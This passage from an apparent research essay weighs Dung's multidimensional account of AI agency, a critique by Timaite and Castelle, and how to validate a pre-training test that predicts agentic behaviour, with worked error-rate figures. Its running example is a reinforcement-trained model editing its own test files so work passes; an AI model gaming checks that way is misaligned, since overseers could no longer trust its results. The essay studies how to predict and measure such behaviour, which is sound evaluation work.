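- Intentionality is acting for reasons, for which it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons.

The first two columns of verdicts below follow Dung, and the last is inferred.

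| Dimension | Plain language model | Game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal, towards accurate prediction | minimal, towards reward | at least minimal, towards its task |
| Autonomy | none, since it waits for a prompt | minimal | none before it gets a task, considerable afterwards |
| Efficacy | none, since it only produces text | low, since its world is virtual | higher, since it changes files and runs programs |
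| Planning | no clear verdict | minimal | probably more than minimal |
| Intentionality | no clear verdict | no clear verdict | unclear |

Dung's rating of virtual worlds seems right for a video game but wrong for software that banks or hospitals rely on.

Under this account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Few pairs of systems could meet this condition. If the five dimensions were independent, one system would be higher on all five in only $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$ of pairs. The dimensions are probably correlated, since Dung holds that the other four all require some goal-directedness, but a regulator who had to choose between two systems would still often get no answer.

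The dimensions are more helpful to the developer with two training plans, who can estimate some of them in advance. Efficacy and much of autonomy depend on the finished model's tools and permissions. For planning, Dung accepts the training method as evidence, because reinforcement learning typically teaches a system to value actions that are rewarded only later. Moving from Plan A to Plan B should therefore increase planning. Connecting Plan A's model to a command line would instead increase its efficacy, without further training, and a single score would not separate the two changes.

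Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject measuring an individual system's agency. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In their view, people attribute agency to one another and to machines in particular social situations, and different observers may reasonably disagree. They also warn that calling a model agentic can shift blame from the company that built it to the model. They make the same criticism of another multidimensional account, so measuring agency along more dimensions wouldn't satisfy them.

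Their warning about blame deserves attention, especially where calling a system an agent might affect who is legally responsible. The argument is less persuasive as an objection to measurement, because disagreement over whether to call Plan B's model an agent doesn't change how often it edits its own tests.

### Checking a before-training test

A developer who used any of these criteria as a test before training would have to find out how often it was wrong. To do that, the developer would need to write down the verdict, the frame and a checkable prediction before each training run. For Plan B, the prediction might be that the model will edit its test files in at least 10 of 100 tasks where it can.

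After training, someone who hasn't seen the verdict should measure the behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested basic skills before looking for goals. The same precaution applies here, since a model that can't find the test files won't edit them. If the developer gives Plan A's model the same tools and tasks, any difference between the two models is evidence of what the reinforcement learning added.

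The developer also needs to report misses and false alarms separately. Suppose someone applies a test to 200 training plans, 20 of which produce a model that edits its tests.

| | Model edits its tests | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test predicted editing | 16 | 18 |
| Test predicted no editing | 4 | 162 |

The test is right in 178 of 200 cases, or 89 percent. Always predicting "no editing" would be right in 90 percent but would never give a warning. The test flags 80 percent of the bad plans and 10 percent of the good ones, so it is worth having, although slightly more than half of its warnings are false.

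Error rates estimated from small samples are also uncertain. If a test caught all 20 bad plans, its true miss rate could still be 14 percent, since a test with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The 20 plans would also have to differ in more than their random seeds, because repeated runs of one design are weak evidence of how the test would do on another. Few developers could afford 200 full-size training runs, so most of the cases would have to come from small models, and the error rates might not hold for large ones.
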